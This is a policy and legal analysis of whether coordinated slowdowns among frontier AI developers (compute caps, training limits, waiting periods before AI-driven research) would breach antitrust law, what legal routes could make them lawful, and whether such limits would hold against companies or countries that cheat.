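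The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, or €875 million in all. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before found a cartel based only on holding back technical development, without price fixing or market sharing. It told the companies that some of their cooperation was acceptable, such as a standard filler neck for the tanks and joint work on the software that controls the dose.

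An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful under Article 101 if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. In a decision published in 2000, the Commission allowed washing machine makers that together accounted for over 90 percent of European sales to stop producing their least efficient models. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the more efficient machines.

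The washing-machine makers agreed on a minimum standard that removed their worst products, whereas the carmakers agreed on a limit that held back their best. A pacing agreement would limit capability in the hope of raising safety. How a European or American authority would classify it may depend on whether the authority considered the limit on capability or the gain in safety to be the main effect. European law could apply to American companies if their agreement affected the European market, with fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover.

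### Is a cap on training compute an output quota?

Competition law clearly bars competitors from agreeing on how much each will sell, but nobody has tested whether a limit on training compute is the same kind of agreement.

The companies' best argument is that customers buy inference, not training compute. Suppose a developer uses 60 percent of its chips for research and 40 percent for customers, and a company-wide cap reduces research to 40 percent. It could then serve customers with 60 percent of its chips, 50 percent more than before. Output, measured by the number of answers sold, could rise and prices could fall.

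But customers would get answers from weaker models than they would otherwise have had, and Holland & Knight describe an output restriction as covering the quality and pace of production as well as the quantity. Agreements about inputs can also be illegal. During a shortage of durum wheat in the early 1960s, American pasta makers agreed to limit the durum in their pasta to half of the wheat used. In *National Macaroni Manufacturers Association v. FTC* (1965), an appeals court treated this as illegal price fixing because its purpose was to hold down the price of durum. AI companies would have a different purpose, but a joint cap would still reduce demand for chips, so Nvidia might complain as well as the AI companies' subscribers.

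The legal risk would also depend on the cap's design. A cap on yearly growth looks a lot like an agreement to preserve market shares, because it lets a company with four times its rival's compute keep that lead. A fixed cap on each training run is easier to defend because it restricts the leaders most and lets others catch up. A cap on a company's total research compute would be harder to evade, but it is probably the riskiest of the three under Section 1 because it restricts everything the company invests in better products.

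### Are rules on training runs a safety standard?

Private safety standards are common and often lawful, even though competitors help write them. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a standards meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code. The Supreme Court refused to exempt them from antitrust law. But it recognised that standards can benefit competition when they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedures prevent biased members from controlling the result.

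A containment standard for reinforcement learning fits this description quite well, because it sets a minimum level of security and lets any company that meets it train as capable a model as it likes. The rule against letting automated graders see a model's written reasoning is similar, since it preserves a safety tool with little loss of capability. If the companies published their evidence, let outside experts draft the rules and allowed each developer to meet them in its own way, a court would probably apply the rule of reason.

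Other rules on training runs look more like agreements to hold down quality. A joint limit on the amount of RL would make every company's models less capable in order to slow all the companies down. A common start date for pretraining is even closer to the government's 1969 allegation that carmakers had agreed that none of them would install new equipment early. Fixed stops for testing are a mixed case. Agreeing to test at each doubling of effective compute sets a minimum standard, while agreeing to then wait two weeks whatever the tests find is mainly a delay.

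Even a safety standard set in good faith can harm rivals. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a company that helps set a threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can reach the market. That concern would be greater if only the largest companies could afford to meet the standard.

### Is a limit on AI-driven research an agreement not to innovate?

Of the three limits, the one on AI-driven AI research compares least favorably with past competition cases. Companies use AI in research to find better methods sooner, and the limit would exist to slow that down. The 1969 complaint accused the carmakers of eliminating competition in research and development, and the 2021 decision punished a restriction on technical development alone. Neither binds an American court. It may help the AI companies a little that the carmakers held back a technology that protected the public,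 whereas a pacing agreement would hold back one that its members consider dangerous.

A ban on full recursive self-improvement would be the easiest version to defend today, because no company yet has an AI that can build its own successor without human help. Subscribers would struggle to show that they had lost anything. The ban would be harder to defend if the technology became possible, because companies would then be agreeing not to develop it.

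The waiting period would affect companies immediately, but it is short, and the developer could still sell the model during it. Companies might defend it as an ancillary restraint, which is a restriction that supports a lawful joint project. The project could be a joint programme to test each new model, with the waiting period used to finish the tests before the model helped to build another. A plaintiff would reply that the companies could test models together without promising to delay their own research, and the defence would fail if a court agreed.

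A fixed 90-day wait, whatever the tests found, would be harder to justify than one that ended when testing was complete. A joint ceiling on compute for AI researchers would be even harder to justify, because it would restrict research permanently and has no obvious connection to a particular test.

The table separates established rules from predictions about these untested agreements.

| Agreement among companies | Settled American law | Untested question | Likely risk (inference) |
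|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Sales quotas between competitors are normally per se illegal | Does training compute count as output? | High |
| Limit on the amount or timing of training | Courts can condemn agreements that reduce quality | Is a slower schedule a safety measure or a delay? | High |
| Containment or monitoring standard | Private standards can be lawful under the rule of reason | How far may companies go in enforcing it? | Lowest of the five |
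| Waiting period before AI-driven research | Ancillary restraints must support a lawful project | Is the delay necessary for joint testing? | High, but lower if tied to tests |
| Ceiling on compute for AI researchers | An agreement to limit output needs more than a good motive | Is less research the same as less output? | High |

### Where the lawyers disagree

Felstead and Holland & Knight both consider a formal pacing agreement dangerous under current law, but they suggest different ways to reduce the danger. Holland & Knight put much weight on what the companies promise. They contrast an agreement to slow down collectively with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company decides its own timetable. The second would be much safer legally, but it would not limit the companies' pace.

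*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) treats a pause as one of several forms of cooperation, alongside joint testing, incident reports and shared technical standards. Felstead's 2026 article distinguishes three versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a failed safety test leads developers to pause work on similar models. The competition-law risk is low if each company decides for itself under public pressure, and much higher if the companies sign a formal agreement. An intermediate version, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

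The French news article *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that competition-law specialists in the United States also fear a collective slowdown could be an illegal agreement between rivals.

A court could ask what lawful project the limit supports and what customers lose because of it. A compute cap alone would be hard to defend, because it supports no joint project and makes models worse than they would have been. A testing programme with a short wait would be easier to justify as a joint project, but the companies would still have to address what customers lose.

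### When does a shared slowdown become an agreement?

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company may slow down alone, even in the hope that others will follow. In a 2015 judgment about text-message prices, quoted by the law firm Duane Morris, an appeals court said that a company may raise its price and count on its competitors to do the same, provided it doesn't communicate with them. By the same logic, Anthropic's 14-day wait is lawful under Section 1 if the company adopted it independently, and so is an identical wait that OpenAI chose for its own reasons.

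It is harder to tell whether companies have made an agreement when their executives call for cooperation in public and rivals reply. On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent people across the country who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini from 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay. Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that they seek damages and an order against joint limits on development speed, computing and training, or release dates. The order would leave each company free to take safety measures on its own.

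The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* alleges that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed their agreement in public (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). It treats Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' support as the acceptance, and contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs argue that the law doesn't allow competitors "to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They don't claim that the safety concerns are false.

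This theory has some precedent. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all of them as recipients and asking them to impose minimum ticket prices. The Supreme Court held that the distributors could form an illegal conspiracy by going along with the plan, knowing the others had been invited too, even if they never agreed directly with each other.

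The AI companies' public statements were much vaguer than the cinema operator's, which specified prices. Amodei's essay contained no ceiling or timetable that rivals could accept. The suit also came only six days after the essay, so it would be hard to show that subscribers had already received worse models because of it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs do point to earlier contacts, dating the coordination to July, when a statement from the leading companies described the pressure not to slow down alone.

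Two later remarks may be more useful to the plaintiffs. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation, and Stan reports that the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed several weeks of work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the risk, and Altman's remark as evidence of intent. But Altman's full sentence, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, is about providing confidence in AI safety, not about slowing development. Talks about safety don't necessarily cover the pace of development, but the case would be much stronger if these talks included limits on training.

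A company can face legal action for publicly inviting a rival to limit competition, even if the rival doesn't accept. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained a settlement from Valassis, a company that printed newspaper coupons, after its executives used a call with investors to tell a rival how the two could end a price war. The FTC relied on its power to stop unfair competition, which doesn't require a completed agreement.

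OpenAI's proposal that developers individually adopt "common limits" comes close to the boundary between acting alone and agreeing with rivals. If OpenAI sets a limit and keeps it whatever its rivals do, it has acted alone. If it promises to keep the limit only if Anthropic does too, and Anthropic adopts the same figure, a court could see an offer and an acceptance. Anthropic made this kind of conditional statement in its June essay, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. To stay clearly within the law, a company has to give up that condition, even though the condition would protect it from being overtaken.

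### What rivals would learn from monitoring

Monitoring creates a separate legal problem because competitors can violate Section 1 by exchanging sensitive information. Courts judge such exchanges under the rule of reason, so they aren't per se illegal. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an appeals court let a case proceed against oil companies that had shared detailed salary data through a consultant. The court was more concerned about current figures than old ones, and more concerned about data on individual companies than broad averages.

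Averages do little to hide individual companies' figures in an industry with so few leaders. If an evaluator publishes the average research compute of two companies, each can work out the other's figure from its own. With four companies, each can work out only the total for the other three.

An independent evaluator doesn't automatically solve this. The law firm Steptoe warns that a shared AI tool holding rivals' confidential data can act as a "hub" that reveals their strategies to one another. METR, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, could be in a similar position if it passed information between them. ProMarket says that an alliance of AI companies that share sensitive information for cybersecurity risks violating Section 1 despite its good intentions.

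The three limits would require different disclosures. An evaluator checking a compute cap could report that each company was below it without giving the amounts. Evidence about training methods would have to stay with the evaluator. Even the dates that show whether a company kept a waiting period can be sensitive, because a competitor who knows when a model finished training can estimate when it will be released. To avoid this, the evaluator could wait until the model was public before reporting whether the company had complied. Rivals would then learn about a violation months late, so the legally safest monitoring would be less useful for maintaining an agreement.

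### Is pacing a cartel?

David Sacks, who helps to lead President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, answered Amodei a day after the September essay. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they had a duopoly at the frontier, and to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". In his view, they already had good commercial reasons to be cautious, because they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers want reliable products.

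Critics with very different politics share some of his suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration has called it "moat-digging", meaning protecting an established business from new rivals, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

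The American Conservative gives the most detailed account of how the companies could profit. They spend so much on training that they lose money, and a joint slowdown would let them spend less without fear that a competitor would overtake them. The magazine compares inspections to the publication of railway rates in the nineteenth century, which it says helped a cartel catch members who secretly offered discounts. It also cites the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, through which the US government helped industries limit competition.

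The usual reply to Sacks is that one company slowing down by itself does little good. Anthropic argued in its June essay, quoted by Felstead, that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society the wider deliberation it needs. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work in 2026, so they can act without permission, but those pauses were short and left their rivals free to continue.

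Sacks also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies "to agree not to build it". A duopoly that did so would be making the kind of agreement that Section 1 is most likely to prohibit, and an official's encouragement wouldn't protect it. In *Socony-Vacuum*, the oil companies argued that government employees had known about their programme and approved of it. The Supreme Court said that only the procedure Congress had laid down could give them immunity.

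The argument about profit is harder to answer. The companies would save money from a slowdown, and Amodei's request for regulation doesn't prove that his motives are pure, since the railways and the industries of the 1930s also wanted government help. Under the per se rule, his motives would hardly matter. But the cartel charge fits some limits better than others. A ceiling on growth would protect the leaders' position, while a waiting period would most slow the company whose new models speed up its research most. Sacks himself notes that Anthropic and OpenAI claim recursive self-improvement is widening their lead. If that is true, a waiting period would take away part of the advantage that a cartel of leaders would most want to keep.

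## What could make such an agreement lawful?

A pacing agreement could face lawsuits from the federal government, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, and a promise from one of them not to sue doesn't bind the others. National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General* notes that states have recently disagreed in public with federal decisions on several national mergers, and some have brought their own cases. Private plaintiffs can also sue without anyone's permission, as the subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* did.

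Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. But slowing down together is harder to protect legally than sharing safety research. The table's last column gives a judgement about untested uses of each route.

| Route | Who must act | Protection from private and state antitrust suits | Limits it could cover |
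|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | Each company | Good, if the decision is truly independent | All three |
| Standards body | The body and its participants | Lower damages for the body, none for participants | Containment and monitoring rules |
| Notice of joint research | The companies | Lower damages | Joint testing, but probably not a delay |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | None, though it may persuade a court | Safety standards, perhaps a short wait tied to tests |
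| Joint petitioning | The companies | Strong, but only for the request itself | All three, as proposals |
| Defense Production Act agreement | The president and attorney general | A defence against both | Any that helps national defence |
| Statutory exemption | Congress | Whatever the statute provides | Any that Congress names |
| Direct legal limit | Congress or a state | Strong, because rivals make no agreement | All three |

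### Each company acts alone

A company that acts alone makes no agreement, so it can immediately cap its own training compute, change its training methods or keep a new model out of AI research, without filing anything or waiting for approval. It can also let outsiders check that it keeps its word. Holland & Knight point out that embedding evaluators doesn't require coordination with competitors.

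Proving that the decision was independent is difficult. If a company announces a 60-day wait a week after meeting its rivals, a jury may doubt that it decided alone. Board minutes that give the company's own reasons would help, but they wouldn't prevent a lawsuit. In November the judge in *Buist* refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. SpaceXAI must keep defending itself alongside its competitors, though the refusal doesn't settle whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

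### A joint standards body

In 1984 Congress passed what is now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) to encourage joint research. A 2004 amendment extended it to organisations that write technical standards. Courts must judge their standard-setting under the rule of reason. If an organisation notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting work on a standard, plaintiffs who sue it over that work can recover only their actual losses, not three times as much.

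To qualify, the organisation must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, follow due process, allow appeals and decide by consensus. A club of frontier developers would probably fail that test. More importantly, the amendment protects the organisation but not the companies that take part, so a plaintiff could still sue OpenAI or Anthropic for triple damages.

This route is also slow. The International Organization for Standardization says its standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication, though a smaller body could move faster.

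A standards body could write containment rules for RL or the rule that keeps automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning. It would have much more trouble defending a ceiling on compute, but it could standardise the measurements any ceiling would need, such as how to count the compute in an RL run or how to decide when a training run ends. Companies could agree on these measurements without agreeing on how much training to do, and a legislature could later adopt the definitions.

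### Notifying the government of joint research

Companies that do research together can get the NCRPA's protection by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The notice names the members and describes the project's aims. The government then publishes a summary, normally within 30 days. The companies don't need approval and can start work immediately.

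The notice limits plaintiffs to their actual losses, plus interest and legal costs, under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. In the earlier example of subscriptions that lost $240 million in value, a company might have to pay $240 million instead of $720 million. The company could still lose the case, and a court could still order the project to stop.

The NCRPA covers joint experiments, testing and the exchange of research results, so a programme to test each new frontier model would fit well. The act is a poor fit for a slowdown because its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict members' other research and development, unless the restriction is reasonably required to stop someone misusing the venture's confidential information.

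The act doesn't cover restrictions on members' other research, such as a cap on training compute or a ban on using a new model to build the next one. That alone doesn't make these restrictions illegal, but the companies would lose the act's lower damages for that part of their agreement. For example, they could notify the government of a 90-day testing programme and still face triple damages over the 90-day wait attached to it.

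### A letter or guidance from the Justice Department

Under the business review procedure, companies can ask the Justice Department's Antitrust Division whether it would sue over a planned arrangement. They have to supply the relevant documents, and the department normally publishes both the request and its answer. It won't review an arrangement that is already under way. The FTC issues advisory opinions under a similar procedure.

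The procedure has no fixed deadline, and a complicated request can take many months. But during the Covid-19 pandemic the two agencies promised to answer urgent public-health requests within seven days of receiving all the necessary information. The department has also used the procedure in computer security, clearing TruSTAR, a platform on which companies would share reports of cyberattacks, in 2014.

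A favourable letter states only the department's present intentions. It doesn't bind a state or a private plaintiff, and the department can change its position. General guidance has the same limits. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, guidance governs only how the agencies use their discretion, though a court may find it persuasive.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, said on 17 September that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. None had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October, Law360 reports, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators, seeking a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

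Woodward was considering an update to the agencies' 2014 statement on sharing information about cyber threats. That statement covers technical material such as an attack's signature or a way to block it. According to Mondaq, it is a useful model for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but it doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

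The agencies are also revising their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead wants new guidelines on when a court should judge a pause under the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright. Even such guidelines wouldn't decide a private lawsuit, but the companies could cite them.

### Asking for a limit together

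Competitors may lobby together for a law that would restrict competition. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act didn't apply to railways' campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, even though the railways wanted to damage a competitor.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could therefore lawfully write a bill together that caps training compute and send it to Congress. The protection is automatic, applies in private lawsuits and generally also holds against claims under state law. It doesn't cover sham petitions, which use the process itself to obstruct a competitor. By the same reasoning, the approach to Congress that Law360 reported is lawful even if critics are right about the companies' motives.

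The companies can't, however, agree to observe the cap while they wait for Congress to pass it. In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers*, the lawyers who refused cases to get higher pay also argued that they were petitioning the government. They lost because the boycott was their means of pressuring the city, not the result of a law they had asked for. A joint slowdown meant to push Congress to act could be found unlawful for the same reason.

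### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law mostly about obtaining supplies for national defence, lets the government bring competitors together. No other route under existing law would protect an agreement among rivals nearly as well.

1. The president, or an official with delegated authority, finds that conditions may directly threaten national defence.
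2. The official announces a meeting, invites the companies and other interested parties, chairs the discussion and keeps a full record.
3. The attorney general consults the FTC and decides whether a less anticompetitive agreement, or none at all, could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The agreement can go ahead only if the answer is no.
4. The government publishes the agreement, monitors it and may change or end it. It expires after five years unless the government renews it.

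A company that follows the agreement can use that as a defence against civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. It must prove that it acted within the agreement, and it loses the defence if it acted in order to break antitrust law.

The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate the manufacture and distribution of medical supplies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting in May, and the agreement took effect in August. That is quick for antitrust law, but frontier developers can train a new model in three months.

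Section 708 could in principle cover any of the three limits, but the 2020 agreement was meant to increase supply. A pacing agreement would restrict AI development, which the government treats as important to national defence. The attorney general would have to find that nothing less restrictive would achieve the agreement's purpose, which would be easier for a short waiting period than for a cap on all research compute. The White House would also have to support the agreement, and President Trump has called fear of AI a "hoax".

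The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much looser. Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it is voluntary and covers how each company supervises itself, through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It doesn't limit training compute, training methods or AI-driven research, and Trump's signature doesn't create the defence that Section 708 provides.

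### Should Congress grant an exemption?

Congress can exempt a pacing agreement from antitrust law, including state antitrust law if the statute expressly covers it. The exemption would block antitrust cases by private plaintiffs as well as prosecutors, provided the companies did only what it allowed. But nobody knows how long Congress would take to pass an exemption.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a narrow precedent from a field close to AI safety. In it, Congress exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchanged information about cyber threats and defences. A similar exemption for AI could protect conversations about dangerous models. According to Stan, this is roughly the narrow waiver that Amodei wanted. The exemption that Law360 describes is much broader, because it would cover the slowdown itself.

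An exemption with strict conditions can also lead to litigation over whether the companies met them. In 1994 Congress let universities agree on how to calculate financial aid if they admitted students without considering their ability to pay. Students sued a group of universities in 2022, alleging that some had favoured the children of wealthy donors and so did not qualify for the exemption. Several paid large settlements without admitting wrongdoing. A pacing exemption that depended on "genuine" safety work would invite the same kind of dispute.

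Competition officials mostly oppose an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, made the "moat-digging" charge. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on development limits. Lina Khan, one of his predecessors, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Antitrust Division, told an interviewer that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

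Kanter's argument holds for threat reports and joint testing, but not for a coordinated slowdown, which current law may well prohibit. Anyone who rejects an exemption for a slowdown has to argue either that companies shouldn't slow down together or that the government should set the pace instead.

The fear that a waiver would entrench incumbents supports the second position. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and smaller technology companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. If those developers could lawfully agree on a compute ceiling, a newcomer would have to accept terms it had no part in writing or stay outside the group. If it stayed outside, its investors might ask why it hadn't signed the safety agreement.

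An exemption would also remove a source of scrutiny. A plaintiff whose case survives the early stages can demand internal emails and question executives under oath. With a broad exemption, a court might dismiss the case before the plaintiff could do either, even if the companies had used their safety talks to discuss prices. Congress could reduce this risk by excluding prices and customers from the exemption, requiring a government official to attend and setting an expiry date. Felstead opposes a general exemption but supports a narrow mechanism, with conditions that stop companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion.

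Hanley and Rao reject the exemption and instead suggest a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Mondaq advises companies that want to talk under current law to define the project narrowly, keep sensitive business information out of it, each make their own decisions, and check whether the arrangement would shut anyone out. This advice is sensible for sharing research, but it rules out a binding limit on pace.

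The disagreement was still unresolved in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether a coordinated slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

### A law that sets the limit

If Congress imposes a limit, rivals don't need to agree on one. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because obeying a binding law is plainly not a conspiracy. The Supreme Court reasoned the same way in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986). It rejected landlords' argument that the city's rent controls amounted to price fixing, because the city had imposed the controls by itself, without any agreement.

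The law has to set the limit, not just tell companies to negotiate one. California once let wine producers choose resale prices, which the state then enforced. The Supreme Court struck that system down in *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980) because the state didn't supervise the prices. A state law that let frontier developers choose their own compute ceiling would have the same weakness unless state officials actively reviewed the figure.

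A legal minimum doesn't protect an agreement to exceed it either. If the law requires every developer to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, each may independently choose to wait 90, but if they promise one another to do so, the extra 30 days are the result of an agreement between competitors.

Amodei's second essay relies much more on legislation than his first. Under its five principles, the law and its regulators would set the requirements, so developers could comply without making promises to each other. In passages quoted by thezvi, he also opposes weakening ordinary liability. Under his plan, a company that followed the law could still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

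Two bills show how far apart lawmakers are. The Sanders–Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go beyond all three limits. Besides permanently banning superintelligence, it would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place, Common Dreams reports.

The FRONTIER Act is much milder. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the July text would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" in those areas. A June draft by the same two lawmakers proposed overriding state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of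 state laws* (2026) reported.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version in which stronger state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she was also planning to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. These would show regulators how quickly companies were automating their research, but wouldn't slow the automation. Obernolte hadn't accepted the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

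The midterm elections improved the prospects for regulation. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and the new Congress meets in January 2027. But overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Unless Trump agrees to it, a law that slows AI would need votes from at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

Several states could act sooner, so the dispute over their powers matters for pacing. A company can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas. If one state required a 60-day wait and another 90, a developer doing business in both would probably wait 90 days everywhere, so the strictest large state could set the pace for the whole country. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker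 from Utah, opposes a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI", but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, replied that companies need one consistent national approach and that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most.

Anthropic has said since June that Congress shouldn't override state safety laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposed framework. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says the company's lobbying suggests otherwise. According to him, the only federal bill it has supported is an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Bullock proposes testing Amodei's sincerity by writing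 the strong bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

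## Would the limits hold against companies and countries that reject them?

A company may secretly break even a lawful limit, and a state may leave the agreement that imposes it. How long any of the three limits would last therefore depends on what companies and governments expect to gain by breaking it.

### When does cheating pay?

Four things matter: how large the gain is, how soon it comes, how soon others notice, and what penalty follows. Suppose a company would gain $10 billion from a forbidden model, but would lose that gain if inspectors caught it before the model was finished. If they catch it in time with probability p, cheating stops paying once the penalty exceeds:

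$10 billion × (1 − p) ÷ p

If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty has to be $10 billion. If the chance is 20%, it has to be $40 billion, and if the chance is 90%, about $1.1 billion is enough.

A company that breaks a voluntary agreement with other companies faces almost no penalty. The others can denounce it and drop the limit themselves, but a court is unlikely to enforce a contract that antitrust law may prohibit. A regulator, by contrast, can fine the company or block its model's release.

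Fines work badly when winning the race is worth more than the profits made along the way. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers that can work faster by skipping safety precautions. If one developer skips them and its rival doesn't, they split each round's benefit in proportion to their speed, so a developer working twice as fast gets two-thirds instead of half. A 25 percent chance of being caught and losing that benefit brings its average back down to half. But the faster developer also finishes the race in half the time and takes the whole final prize, so losing a few rounds' benefit may not deter it.

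Nobody can fine a superpower in the ordinary way. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares the value of an agreement that both states keep, set at 1, with the value of winning a race. Suppose winning is worth 2, losing is worth nothing, and the race has a 10 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that is also worth nothing. If the other side notices a violation quickly, the first state to defect has roughly an even chance of winning. The expected value of defecting is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, which is less than the 1 it gets by complying. If the state can build a secret lead that raises its chance of winning to 80 percent, the expected value rises to 1.44, and it does better by defecting.

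Speed of detection matters as much as certainty. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that an inspectorate that finds a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied learns of the violation too late to warn anyone. He wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that rise in steps, from extra inspections to the loss of market access.

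### How much would a cheat gain from breaking each limit?

Breaking a compute cap brings a large gain, but only after months of training. If methods improve threefold a year and one developer secretly uses ten times the permitted compute, rivals that comply need a little over two years to catch up (log 10 ÷ log 3). If the agreement also slows research, so that methods improve only 1.5-fold a year, they need more than five and a half years. A developer therefore gains more from a single violation when the agreement is better at slowing research. Inspectors have a good chance of stopping the run before it produces anything useful if it takes place in a data centre they already monitor, but they may never find a run in a hidden one.

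Companies have much more incentive to break some rules on training methods than others. Most would probably follow a rule to keep automated graders away from a model's written reasoning, even with little enforcement, because they would gain little by breaking it. But exceeding a limit on the amount of reinforcement learning could make a model much more capable, and an evaluator might notice only by checking the training records.

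A company that ignores a waiting period benefits from the first day. If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, breaking a 90-day rule saves 30 days of work. An inspector who checks access logs every three months may discover this only after the company has gained most of the benefit. The regulator could make the company wait longer to use its next model, but if that model gives the same speedup, the company loses only a third of a day's work for each extra day it waits. An extra 90 days therefore cancels the gain if inspectors catch every violation, but it takes 270 days if they catch only one in three.

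That is manageable while AI speeds up research only moderately. But companies would be most tempted to skip the waiting period when it mattered most, in the strong feedback loop described earlier. There, a company that never waited would finish its fifth model almost five months before one that waited 90 days each time.

### A race between two powers

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, models when two rivals would choose to stop. Its four parameters are the leader's capability advantage, the size of the winner's prize, the harm from losing control of a superintelligence, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build one.

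Each side either races or accepts a moratorium. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the other side gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A winner that raced has an 85 percent chance of keeping control. If it loses control, both sides suffer a loss of C, which may be greater than the value of winning.

A simplified version with two equal rivals shows how the parameters interact. If both accept the moratorium, each can expect 1 − W/2. If one races alone and is certain to win, it can expect 0.85 − 0.15C. Breaking the moratorium therefore pays when:

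W > 0.3 × (1 + C)

If the winner takes everything (W = 1), a side will break the moratorium unless it thinks losing control is at least 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. If winning brings only half as much advantage, that threshold falls to about 0.7. Even when the moratorium is better for both sides, neither wants to stop alone, because it would give up its chance of winning and still face the danger from its rival.

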